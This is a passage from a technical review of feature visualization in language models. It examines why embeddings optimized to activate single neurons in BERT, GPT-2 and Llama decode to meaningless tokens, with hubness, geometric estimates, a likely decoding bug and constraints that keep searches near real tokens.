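| Llama-3-8B | 75,630 | 9,633 | 34,902 |

In OPT, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, one token was among the ten nearest to almost all the others. Most of the hubs, meaning tokens that are near neighbors of unusually many others, were junk, such as "madeupword0000" in OPT and long runs of spaces in Pythia. In four of the five models, the biggest hub was near fewer tokens under cosine similarity than under the other measures. This is some support for using cosine similarity, but it nearly eliminated hubs only in OLMo.

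Nielsen and colleagues obtained these figures by decoding real tokens, and optimized vectors may fare worse. *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni, 2014) compared real and computed vectors in a translation task. They learned a linear map from English word vectors to Italian ones and applied it to 1,500 new words. When they listed the 20 nearest neighbours of each true Italian vector, no word appeared in more than 11 lists. With the computed vectors, the maximum was 57, or 40 with a regularized map. The top hubs, or words that appeared in the most lists, included "blockmonthoff" and "04.02.05". A soft prompt is also a computed vector, but it comes from a very different procedure, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

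The simplest response is to filter out the tokens that keep appearing as matches. McCormick (2025) compares vectors from inside GPT-2 with its vocabulary, finds that the closest matches are often very frequent or very rare tokens, and removes them. This makes the lists easier to read, but it can also remove correct answers. When *Language Model Features* ran every token through the smallest GPT-2, "ItemTracker" activated coordinate 0 of the second block's output the most, and a filter for odd strings would probably discard it.

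Dinu and colleagues instead reverse the search. For each word, they rank a large set of computed vectors by similarity to that word, then assign each vector the word in whose list it ranks highest. A hub is close to many vectors, but only one of them can be first in its list, so most are assigned to other words. With 5,000 training pairs and no regularization, this raised translation accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%. The same method could work on a few hundred optimized vectors at once. It would correct only errors caused by hubs, though, and in the small example above, "cat" is the wrong answer even though it isn't a hub.

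### Decoding several vectors

If the soft prompt has several vectors, the usual procedure decodes each position separately. This assumes that the best token for one position doesn't depend on the tokens at the others, which is false for any neuron that responds to a phrase. Suppose a neuron fires on "New York" and "Los Angeles". The search may settle on a blend of the two at both positions, and if the first vector is slightly closer to "New" and the second to "Angeles", the prompt decodes to "New Angeles". Each token is a reasonable choice for its vector, but the neuron may not respond to the pair.

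Even without a blend, the search tuned each vector to the exact values of the others. Replacing one vector with a token changes what the attention blocks pass to the other positions, so the remaining vectors may no longer be the best choices, and the errors can add up. Bäuerle and Wexler had less success with whole sentences than with single words in BERT. That is consistent with errors adding up, although longer inputs are also harder to search.

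A partial solution is to keep a shortlist of tokens for each position and use the model to score the combinations. Ten candidates for each of five positions give 100,000 inputs, which would take the smallest GPT-2 a few seconds at the speed above. This would correct "New Angeles" if "York" or "Los" were shortlisted, but it can't help if the vectors are so far from the relevant tokens that none of them are.

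## What happened when single neurons were tried?

Baeumel and colleagues ran the main test on 924 of BERT's output coordinates, 77 chosen at random from each of the 12 layers. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, about 33 times the 1.28 average for each neuron's best token. But the words closest to those vectors revealed almost nothing about the neurons.

### The closest words in BERT

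The paper lists the three closest words for three neurons, each in the first and the last layer, with their cosine similarities:

| Neuron | Layer 1 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | triple (0.15), slightest (0.14), serie (0.13) | castile (0.16), browser (0.16), a Tibetan punctuation mark (0.15) |
| 225 | swollen (0.12), triassic (0.12), skate (0.12) | contradictory (0.19), cerambycidae (0.17), conflicting (0.16) |
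| 574 | fuscous (0.12), sicilian (0.12), snails (0.12) | overheard (0.14), rfc (0.13), sioux (0.13) |

Only neuron 225 in layer 12 shows any sign of a theme, with "contradictory" and "conflicting". This is weak evidence because synonyms have similar embeddings, and a vector that points slightly towards one will usually point towards the other. The name of a beetle family also came between the two words in the list.

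Across all 924 neurons, the cosine similarity between the optimized vector and its closest word averaged 0.124. For comparison, Baeumel and colleagues give "sofa" a similarity of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". About half the vocabulary has a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 with "sofa". So an optimized vector is about as similar to its closest word as "sofa" is to a word picked at random.

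Poerner and colleagues had already reported a low similarity, 0.24, for their much smaller model in 2018. *Language Model Features* objects that such figures prove little, because cosine similarities shrink as the number of dimensions grows. That is a fair point, so the figures should be compared with those for a random vector. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given word is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero. The largest of 30,522 independent values of that size would be about 0.15. Real embeddings aren't independent, which probably lowers the figure a little. Even so, 0.124 is no better than the result for a random direction, and the average for the last layer, 0.159, is barely better.

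The closest word differed from the most activating one for 99.7% of the 924 neurons, so the two matched for only about three. Random guessing would match once in 30,522 tries, so the decodings may contain a little real information, but far too little to use. The paper doesn't report how strongly the closest words activated their neurons, so they could have done so fairly strongly or not at all.

In the trend that Baeumel and colleagues fitted across layers, the activation produced by the optimized vectors fell from about 53 in the first layer to 32 in the last, while that produced by the best tokens fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The gap therefore narrowed only from about 36-fold to 29-fold. Neurons also varied a lot. The standard deviation for the best tokens was 1.94, larger than their mean, so a few neurons probably respond to some word much more strongly than the rest do.

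### Where the vectors were

The optimized vectors' higher activations must come mostly from their direction rather than their length. The vectors averaged 21.8 in length, against 16.9 for the best words. If a neuron responded in proportion to length, this would raise its activation by only 29%, far less than the observed difference.

These lengths don't show how far the free vector moved. Baeumel and colleagues measured the vectors after BERT's embedding layer, which normally ends by normalizing them. Before any learned rescaling, normalization gives a vector of 768 numbers a length of √768, or about 27.7, so averages of 17 and 22 look like lengths measured after that step. The free vector could have been far longer before normalization. Comparing these lengths is still the right way to rule out length as the explanation, because the first block receives the normalized vector.

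They also plotted the vectors using principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most. The words and the optimized vectors formed separate clouds. This kind of projection can't create a gap between two groups, so the groups are separate in the full space too. About 7,000 of the word points, for non-English symbols and unused tokens, formed two clouds apart from the other words.

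A faulty search probably doesn't explain the single-neuron results, because the same settings recovered the intended word in up to 67% of cases when the target was a suitable group of neurons. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but they acknowledge that the vectors may instead be adversarial inputs.

### Trying every token in GPT-2

*Language Model Features*, which has no named author or date, reports a smaller test on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For the first four coordinates of a block's output, it compares optimized embeddings with the tokens that activate each coordinate most. The gradient search used two objectives, one that reduced the distance between the output and its target and one that increased their cosine similarity.

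| Method | Coordinate 0 | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, block 1 | Pwr | Claud | Peb | View |
| Every token, blocks 2, 4 and 8 | ItemTracker | watched | Peb | (@ |
| Gradient search, distance | for | im | G | dollar sign |
| Gradient search, cosine | exclamation mark | quotation mark | qu | dollar sign |

The gradient search never found the right token, and its two versions agreed only on the dollar sign. This matches the BERT result, but four coordinates are a very small sample, and the page gives no activations for the tokens the search returned.

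The last row is also odd. GPT-2's vocabulary is numbered from 0 and starts with the printable characters in their standard computer order: exclamation mark, quotation mark, hash sign, dollar sign. For coordinates 0, 1 and 3, the search returned the exclamation mark, quotation mark and dollar sign, which are tokens 0, 1 and 3. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

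### "called called called called called"

The same page reports a repeated "called" for coordinate 2000 in Llama. When the search read all five positions, the next four coordinates also gave repetitions, with "Item", "ura", "vec" and "eme" each appearing five times.

Blocks 1, 4 and 8 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama all gave these strings. So did the first blocks of the 13-billion and 30-billion versions, even though the largest had trained on more text. The 32nd block of the 13-billion version, run without the blocks before it, also gave the same strings for the coordinates tested. The results differed only deep inside the largest model, where the string for coordinate 2000 at block 32 began with "called" and continued with unrelated pieces.

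*Language Model Features* takes this as evidence that Llama models of different sizes learn closely aligned features, and suggests that this alignment might make it easier to build new models by combining layers from existing ones. The finding would be remarkable because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use coordinate 2000 for the same thing. The numbering is arbitrary, since swapping coordinates 2000 and 2001 throughout a model and rearranging its weights to match would leave its outputs unchanged.

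The untrained Llama gave the same five strings at block 1, which undermines this interpretation. Nothing in a model with random weights can connect coordinate 2000 with "called", so the connection must come from the procedure.

The decoder was most likely returning the token whose vocabulary number matched the coordinate's number, as the three markers for coordinates 0, 1 and 2 already suggested. If it did the same for the higher coordinates, "called" should be entry 2000 in Llama's vocabulary, "Item" entry 2001, and so on. This is a prediction, because *Language Model Features* doesn't give the vocabulary numbers of these five tokens, but anyone with Llama's tokenizer could check it.

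Other details on the page fit the same explanation. When the search maximized coordinates 0 to 3 together, the five positions decoded to a mixture of the same three markers. Maximizing coordinates 2000 to 2003 together gave "vec", "called", "ura", "called" and "vec", each of which is the token belonging to one of the target coordinates. When the search read only one position, the others often decoded to the same tokens in the trained and untrained models ("are" in the first position, "I" in the second and "lass" in the last), even though the models have different embedding tables.

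A simple bug could produce all of this. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, each free vector has 4,096 numbers. The code might have skipped the pseudoinverse and picked the largest of these numbers instead of the largest token weight. Because of the shortcut through the residual stream, the search tends to raise coordinate 2000 of the input. Once that coordinate is the largest in the vector, the code would return 2000 and the tokenizer would print token number 2000.

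*Sentence Representation with Language Models*, from the same website, starts its searches with every number close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the Llama search started the same way, the largest of the 4,096 numbers would initially be about 0.68, so coordinate 2000 would need to rise by only about 0.2 to overtake it. The bug would also explain why the model's size made no difference, since all three Llamas share a vocabulary and have a coordinate 2000.

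This is an inference, because the page does not include the code for the Llama search and some other mistake could have had the same effect. The decoding rule seems sound. The code in *Sentence Representation with Language Models* uses the pseudoinverse, and *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* checked the rule on real GPT-2 embeddings. The correct token got a weight of about 0.01, and the others typically got 0.001 or less.

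The bug should also keep the ID of every token decoded from the 7-billion-parameter Llama below 4,096, although the vocabulary has about 32,000 entries. Correct decoding would have no such limit, so checking the token IDs would be an easy way to test for the bug.

### Why an untrained model is a useful control

The result "called called called" is misleading, though it looks like a successful visualization. "Called" is a real word, it repeats at every position, and it comes back when someone reruns the search with a different layer or a larger model. The repetition also matches what researchers expect from the early layers of vision models, where they see repeated image patterns. These signs could not have exposed the problem, because a decoder that just printed the coordinate's number would also give perfectly consistent results. The problem was exposed only by testing a model for which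 the right answer was known to be "nothing".

The search over every token passes this test. In the trained 117-million-parameter GPT-2, "Peb" was the best token for coordinate 2 at blocks 1, 2, 4 and 8. In an untrained copy, the best token was "policy" at block 1, "consuming" at block 4 and "N" at block 8. The agreement between blocks therefore comes from training. It is also less mysterious than *Language Model Features* suggests, because each block adds to a running sum, so a token that gives coordinate 2 a large value early can remain the best token in later blocks.

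With real tokens, the model sizes no longer agreed. At block 4, the best tokens for coordinates 0 to 3 in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 were "refres", "Flavoring", "carbohyd" and "assetsadobe", none of which matches the smaller model's tokens. In Llama, agreement between layers was also weaker with real tokens. For coordinate 0 of the 7-billion-parameter version, a search that tried every token gave "Hein" at block 1, the end-of-text marker at blocks 4, 8 and 12, and a third token at block 16.

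Passing the test doesn't make a decoding trustworthy. When *Sentence Representation with Language Models* searched for an input that would reproduce the whole output of GPT-2's first block, the trained and untrained models gave clearly different strings, but those from the trained model were junk such as "PsyNetMessage". The control also can't identify which step went wrong. For Llama, the fault could have been in either the objective, which the search could satisfy without using anything the model had learned, or the decoder. Telling them apart takes a further test, such as shuffling the rows of the embedding table and decoding the same vectors again. A working decoder would choose the same embedding at its new row number, whereas one that printed the coordinate's number would print the same number as before.

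Baeumel and colleagues don't report a control with an untrained BERT. Their decodings don't show the Llama problem, since neuron 225 gives "swollen" in one layer and "contradictory" in another. They also took their target from before the feed-forward block's output is added to the running sum, so the search could not raise it just by copying a number from the input. But an untrained BERT would be worth running, because it would show how much of the 33-fold gap comes from the architecture alone. If random weights produced a similar gap, the gap would be weak evidence of what BERT's neurons had learned.

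### Larger models and sparse autoencoder latents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the single-neuron test with free vectors on a larger language model or on sparse autoencoder latents. Researchers who have recently studied latents, such as Cardoso and colleagues, search over real tokens instead. The direct evidence is therefore one careful study of a 2018 model and a web page whose Llama results are probably an artefact.

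Both tested output coordinates, too. A search for a hidden unit might end somewhere more informative, or just as easily in the same empty part of embedding space.

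## Why do the optimized vectors end up far from every token?

The most basic cause is that the objective has no term for closeness to tokens. The search maximizes f(E), which depends only on the neuron's activation, so a step away from every token is as good as a step towards one if both raise the activation equally. This follows from the formula, and it is enough to explain the low cosine similarities in BERT without considering how networks behave on strange inputs.

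Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that prompts trained for tasks also occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens produces gibberish and loses all the gain in performance. Lester and colleagues, however, found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector usually had related meanings, unlike those nearest to a random vector.

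### How close would a random vector come?

The estimate that a random vector's best cosine in BERT would be about 0.15 comes from a short calculation. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With V tokens there are V such cosines, c₁ to c_V. Let C be the largest. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[C]) ≤ E[exp(tC)] ≤ Σ E[exp(tcᵢ)] ≤ V·exp(t²/2d),

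where E[ ] means the average. The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. The third holds because these cosines are no more prone to extreme values than a normal variable with the same standard deviation. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t, which is √(2d ln V), gives

E[C] ≤ √(2 ln V / d).

For BERT, with V = 30,522 and d = 768, the bound is 0.164, which is slightly too high. If the token directions are also random and independent, the standard correction for the largest of many normal values subtracts (ln ln V + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln V)) from √(2 ln V) before dividing by √d. The result is about 0.145.

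The 0.124 that Baeumel and colleagues measured is below both figures. The bound of 0.164 holds for any arrangement of tokens, as long as the optimized vector points in a random direction. Real embeddings are not independent, and clumping lowers the chance level because similar tokens give a random vector fewer separate opportunities for a good match. About 2,000 independent directions would be enough to produce 0.124.

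The chance level depends heavily on the size of the model:

| Model | d | V | √(2 ln V / d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 30,522 | 0.164 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 768 | 50,257 | 0.168 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 128,256 | 0.038 |

A best cosine of 0.124 would be well above chance in either Llama model, so researchers shouldn't compare raw cosines between models.

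The similarity between real words is a stricter baseline. As the "sofa" example showed, unrelated BERT words often have cosines of 0.1 to 0.2 with each other. As a rough model, we can treat each word vector as the sum of a part shared by all words and an individual part unrelated to the other words' individual parts. If two typical words have a cosine of 0.15, a vector pointing along the shared part would have a cosine of √0.15, or about 0.39, with each of them. That is three times what the optimized vectors reached with their closest word. So the optimized vectors seem to lack most of what BERT's word vectors have in common, which fits the separate clouds that Baeumel and colleagues saw.

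In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) decode a random vector in the medium-sized GPT-2 into its nearest tokens, which include "ranch", "aval", "neighb" and "Station". The lists for BERT's neurons look much the same.

### Why distance alone is not the problem

Even a linear neuron would produce this much drift. Suppose a neuron's activation is w·v for inputs v of length 1, and w is unrelated to any particular token. The search ends at the direction of w. The best token has a cosine of about 0.15 with w, so it lies about 81° away and activates the neuron roughly a seventh as strongly. Decoding by dot product still finds this token, because the optimized vector points in the same direction as w.

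So a low cosine doesn't show that the network behaves strangely or that decoding will fail. Decoding fails because of drift combined with nonlinearity, as in the earlier example with four tokens.

The same estimate helps explain the 33-fold gap between optimized vectors and the best words in BERT. For a linear neuron, geometry alone would produce about a sevenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five must have other causes, such as nonlinearity or the slightly greater length of the optimized vectors. This split is rough because the estimate assumes random weights, and a trained neuron's weights are not random.

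### What training leaves unconstrained

Training is a second possible cause. During training, a language model's first layer receives only token embeddings, plus position information in models like BERT, so the loss never directly depends on how the model responds to other vectors. Patel and colleagues conjecture that the space between tokens may therefore be "highly jagged and unruly".

BERT was trained on slightly more than the vectors in its final embedding table. The table changed throughout training, and training also set a random tenth of the numbers in each embedding to zero. But zeroing a tenth of a vector's numbers leaves it with a cosine of about 0.95 with the original, so these altered vectors stay close to their tokens, far from where the optimized vectors end up.

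For a much simpler network, there is a proof that training can leave behaviour away from the data to chance. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a classifier of the form

N(x) = Σ uᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x),

in which training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. Each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs. If all those inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of wᵢ at right angles to the subspace never changes and keeps its random starting value. For example, if one corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it learn nothing, but they still affect the output when someone turns that pixel white.

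These leftover weights give the gradient a component perpendicular to the subspace. Suppose the subspace has ℓ fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional full space, and k of the m hidden units are active at some point in it. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the perpendicular component at that point has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the units are active and the data leave out half the dimensions, this length is at least 0.35, however long training lasts. Gradient ascent from a real input would therefore leave the data subspace at the first step. When the data leave out enough dimensions, a small move off the subspace can reverse the classification.

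The theorem does not apply directly to BERT, because its token embeddings almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, which makes ℓ zero. Melamed and colleagues also show that penalizing large weights can weaken the effect, and BERT's training included such a penalty. It is still a plausible conjecture that training has had little influence on BERT's behaviour in directions where its embeddings barely vary.

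Some evidence also suggests that models behave sensibly between tokens. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on vectors along the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". The model's answer to whether the blend was red moved smoothly from yes to no as the blend shifted from apples to bananas. It treated every blend as a fruit, and for some blends it gave the most common colour as green, which it answered for neither apples nor bananas. Several other models behaved similarly.

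This counts against the idea that everything between tokens is jagged. But a point between the embeddings of two fruits is much closer to real tokens than the optimized vectors are, so we can't infer much from this result about the region where the neuron searches end.

### Traces of the starting point

A third cause may be noise left over from the random initialization. If a neuron's activation doesn't depend on some direction in embedding space, the gradient has no component along that direction, so gradient ascent never changes the vector's starting value there.

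BERT's first normalization gives one exact example. It subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, so adding the same constant to all of them has no effect, and removing that constant would not improve the search's result. But this is only one direction, and the normalization removes the constant before the first block anyway. Whether many other directions also have no effect on BERT's neurons is an open question.

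Leftover noise would lower the cosine with every word. If the useful part of a vector has cosine c with a word, and noise at right angles to both is r times as long as the useful part, the cosine falls to

c / √(1 + r²).

If c is 0.67, as it is for "sofa" and "couch", noise five times as long as the useful part would reduce the cosine to 0.13.

The BERT search might have started with a lot of noise because the 30,522 token weights it adjusted were initially random. If these weights were independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the starting vector would be about √30,522, or 175, times as long as a typical token embedding. That length could also help explain the unusually high learning rate.

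Experiments on other tasks confirm that the starting point matters. Lester and colleagues found that when they started a vector at the embedding of a class label, that label was often still among its nearest tokens after training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, the vectors' nearest text tokens stayed close to those at the start, even when the vectors had to stand in for a missing class name. In that case, their nearest image patches showed the missing object, so the vectors had learned something that their nearest words would not reveal.

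Optimizing for the same goal from different random starts can produce very different vectors. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a 64-token passage, and repeated this from several random starts for each passage. Almost no pairs of vectors for the same passage had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many were no more alike than vectors for different passages.

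It seems likely that the embedding space contains many separate solutions and that the starting point determines which one the search finds. Leftover noise can't be the whole explanation. If two solutions differed only in directions that the model ignores, every point on the line between them would work too, but Kuratov and colleagues found errors on every such line they examined.

### Why the vector keeps getting longer

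Normalization can also increase the distance from tokens without affecting the neuron. Suppose the activation depends only on the direction of v, so that f(cv) = f(v) for every positive c. Moving along v changes nothing, so the gradient must be at right angles to v. By Pythagoras, the length after one step is

‖v + η∇f‖² = ‖v‖² + η²‖∇f‖².

The vector therefore gets longer at every step until the gradient reaches zero, although the extra length does not increase the activation. The proof is exact when the activation depends only on the vector's direction, which is nearly true of BERT once the free vector is much longer than the position and segment vectors added to it. In Baeumel and colleagues' version, the same argument applies to the list of token weights, because doubling every weight doubles the vector.

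This growth increases the Euclidean distance to every token but doesn't change the cosines, so it can't explain the figure of 0.124. It is, however, a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a large distance.

### Is there a token manifold?

Researchers often describe optimized vectors as "off the token manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. The description is informative only if the tokens look like a sample from a smooth surface with fairly few dimensions and no very sharp bends, because a surface that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points, including a vocabulary.

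*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. On a surface with k dimensions, the count grows roughly as r^k, so plotting log count against log r gives a straight line with slope k. The paper rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly. A looser hypothesis allows the slope to fall as r grows but not to rise.

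| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected at | Looser hypothesis rejected at (small r, large r) | Median dimension (small r, large r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The rejections involve only about 0.1% of the tokens in each model. A single exception is enough to rule out a perfectly smooth surface, but the surface could still be mostly smooth with a few flaws. The results also depend on an assumed limit on how sharply the surface bends, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

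Their other argument is that the number of dimensions varies greatly from token to token. Much of this variation now looks like an artefact. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found that very short embeddings near the origin are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens. These short embeddings are all almost the same distance from a given token, so the count of neighbours jumps suddenly at that distance, which looks like a very high dimension.

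When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and reran the test on 4,000 tokens, the median dimension at small distances fell from 507 to 41. The number of tokens with formal rejections hardly changed, falling from three to two. The same correction lowers the estimates in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025), which describes embedding spaces as surprisingly low-dimensional. Its estimates for the Pythia models rise from 27 to 122 with model size, but they stay between about 10 and 17 when the shortest embeddings are removed.

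Lee and colleagues also argue that tokens lie near a lower-dimensional manifold, but their evidence is weaker. For each token, they took its 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among them. In the medium GPT-2, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the examples they list needed between 508 and 635. A random cloud with no such structure needed 611, so many tokens are barely distinguishable from it by this measure. Numbers and years were among the clearest exceptions.

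If Quemy's figure of 41 dimensions is about right, the search would leave the surface very easily. In a 768-dimensional space, on average only 41/768, or about 5%, of a random step's squared length lies along a 41-dimensional surface. But staying on the surface would not bring the search to a token either, since nearly all of the surface lies between tokens. "Off the token manifold" is therefore best read as "not close to any token".

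### How much can one vector do?

Most of embedding space is very far from any token. In BERT's 768 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁵ has a cosine similarity of at least 0.33 with any of the 30,522 tokens, and 0.33 is only the similarity between "sofa" and "pillows". Models can still respond in very specific ways to vectors this far from every token.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much of a model's output one altered input vector can determine. For each search, Fort picked a random text and a random sequence of target tokens, then adjusted the text's first embeddings for 300 steps to make the model output exactly that sequence. Fort recorded the target length at which half the searches succeeded. Kuratov and colleagues searched for up to 5,000 steps and counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least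 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens.

| Model | d | Fort: random tokens | Kuratov and colleagues: random words | Kuratov and colleagues: book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 141 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | – | 792 | 1,568 |

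The figures are the number of output tokens that one vector could determine. The random words matter most here because the model can't guess them from its knowledge of language, so nearly all the information must come from the vector.

Fort found that the number of output tokens a free vector can control grows roughly in proportion to its number of coordinates. In the Pythia models, controlling one output token took about 15 to 24 input coordinates. Swapping real tokens was far less effective. In the smallest Pythia, it took about eight input tokens to control one output token, while a single free vector controlled 24. At that rate, controlling 24 output tokens would take nearly 200 input tokens.

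A vector can hold far more information than a single token provides, which helps explain the difference. Choosing one of Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens provides about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, enough in principle to specify about 3,860 tokens. The 792 tokens of random words are about a fifth of this limit, so the model can't use all the capacity, but it uses far more than one token provides.

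Neither study maximized a neuron. Still, if one free vector can make a model output hundreds of arbitrary tokens, it is not surprising that one can also raise a neuron's activation much higher than any word does. The search chooses from an enormous range of inputs that the model can distinguish, and in BERT only 30,522 of them are tokens.

### Why drift does less harm in images

Image searches drift too, as the noisy results of unregularized searches show. But as Baeumel and colleagues point out, any vector can be plotted as an image. A person can look at the result directly and may recognize a dog's face through the noise. An optimized embedding has to go through a decoder first, and a small error can produce an unrelated word.

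Natural images also have a simple regularity that a search can use. Each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions capture 90% of the variation among these images, and 216 capture 95%. These directions are mostly smooth patterns, so blurring an image removes much of the detail that natural images lack while preserving much of their usual structure.

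Nobody knows of a rule for embeddings as simple as smoothness is for images. The BERT search favoured the directions in which token embeddings vary most, but it still ended far from every token. Unlike a smooth image, which a person can look at directly, the result doesn't correspond to any word.

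## Can the search be kept close to real tokens?

The objective f(E) has no term that keeps E near real tokens, so researchers have added constraints to try to keep it there, from fixing the length of the vector to forcing it to become a single token by the end of the search. The looser constraints leave most of the problem unsolved. The strictest one, Gumbel-softmax, beat corpus search on a small model in 2018 but was unreliable on BERT in 2020.

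### Fixing the vector's length

The loosest constraint rescales the vector after every step:

v ← ρv/‖v‖,

where ρ is the length of a typical token embedding. This rules out activations that depend on sheer length, such as the misleading peak in the four-token example and the unlimited gains available through Llama's residual stream. It still allows every direction. The low cosines in BERT are a matter of direction, so a fixed length would probably not have raised them.

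### Penalizing distance from the nearest token

A penalty on distance affects direction as well. The search then maximizes

f(v) − λ·minₜ ‖v − eₜ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the penalty pulls v straight towards whichever token is nearest at the time. The search comes to rest where this pull balances the slope of f, at a distance of

‖∇f(v)‖ / 2λ

from that token. A large λ makes the distance small, but it also tends to trap the search at the first token it comes near. To reach another token a distance D away, v has to pass the halfway point, where the pull back has strength λD. A slope steep enough to overcome that pull is, by the formula above, also steep enough to hold v at a distance of D/2 from a token. So if the slope is about the same everywhere, no single λ lets the search move between tokens and then finish close to one. The researcher has to start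 with a weak penalty and strengthen it along the way.

A vector that stays near a token can have a very different effect from that token. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, originally filled in the blank in "The animal that says bark is a ____" with "dog". The blog post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* adjusted the sentence's embeddings until the model filled in the blank as it would for an animal that says "neigh". The vector for "bark" moved by only about 0.8, while "neigh" was about 2.5 away. After 10,000 steps, its nearest token was still "bark", so decoding it would give "bark" again.

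The post then repeated the test with random starting vectors. ModernBERT again reached the target output, and no vector moved far enough to change its nearest token. In Llama 3.2 1B the moves were also short, but the nearest tokens did change. These searches aimed at the model's output and adjusted several vectors at once, so increasing one neuron's activation by adjusting a single vector might take a longer move. Still, they show that a vector's nearest token is a weak guide to its effect on the model, so the penalty has to bring v almost exactly onto the token.

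Baeumel and colleagues mention trying regularizers that pull the vectors towards the populated part of BERT's embedding space. They found indications that these made the vectors more similar to words, and therefore easier to interpret, but give no figures. The greater similarity is expected, since the regularizers are designed to produce it. However, it doesn't imply that the vectors are easier to interpret unless the nearest word also activates the neuron.

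### Generating prompts for an output token

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, combined both constraints. Their goal was to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen token. In a comment, Rumbelow describes the recipe: start from cluster centres or from points near the target token, hold the vectors at length 1, penalize their distance from the nearest token, and adjust them to make the target token more probable. Rumbelow also rescaled the token embeddings to length 1, and reports that searching in that space worked better. For two vectors of length 1,

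‖v − eₜ‖² = 2 − 2cos(v, eₜ),

so the penalty then depends only on direction.

According to the post, the method reliably finds prompts that produce the target. Rumbelow thought someone else's similar attempt had probably not given meaningful results because it lacked a distance penalty. But an output token is an easier target than an inner neuron, because the researcher knows which token the output unit stands for and can start the search near it, while nobody knows where to start for an inner neuron. Language models also often repeat words from their input, so a prompt full of the target's near-synonyms is a good first guess for an output token.

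Starting the search from a cluster centre is riskier, because the tokens nearest to the centres were often odd strings like " SolidGoldMagikarp" that rarely belonged to the cluster. A penalty on distance to the nearest token could therefore at first pull the vector towards one of these strings.

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024), a later post on searching over real tokens, points out that Rumbelow and Watkins did not apply their method to hidden features, that it needed a lot of tuning, and that the prompts weren't very sensible. The post describes the results as closer to adversarial examples than to feature visualization.

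### Mixing tokens with a softmax

Other constraints apply to the list of token weights x instead of to the vector. A softmax turns any such list into positive weights that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), with e = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ.

The vector e is now a weighted average of token embeddings, which rules out combinations like 40 times "dog" minus 25 times "Tuesday". It can't be longer than the longest of those embeddings or leave the region they enclose.

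For some neurons this is enough. Suppose f is convex, which means that its value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Then

f(Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢf(eᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ f(eᵢ),

and no mixture can activate the neuron more than the best single token does. The neuron in the four-token example is convex, because it is a sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients. With softmax weights, its highest activation would be at "red", which is the right answer.

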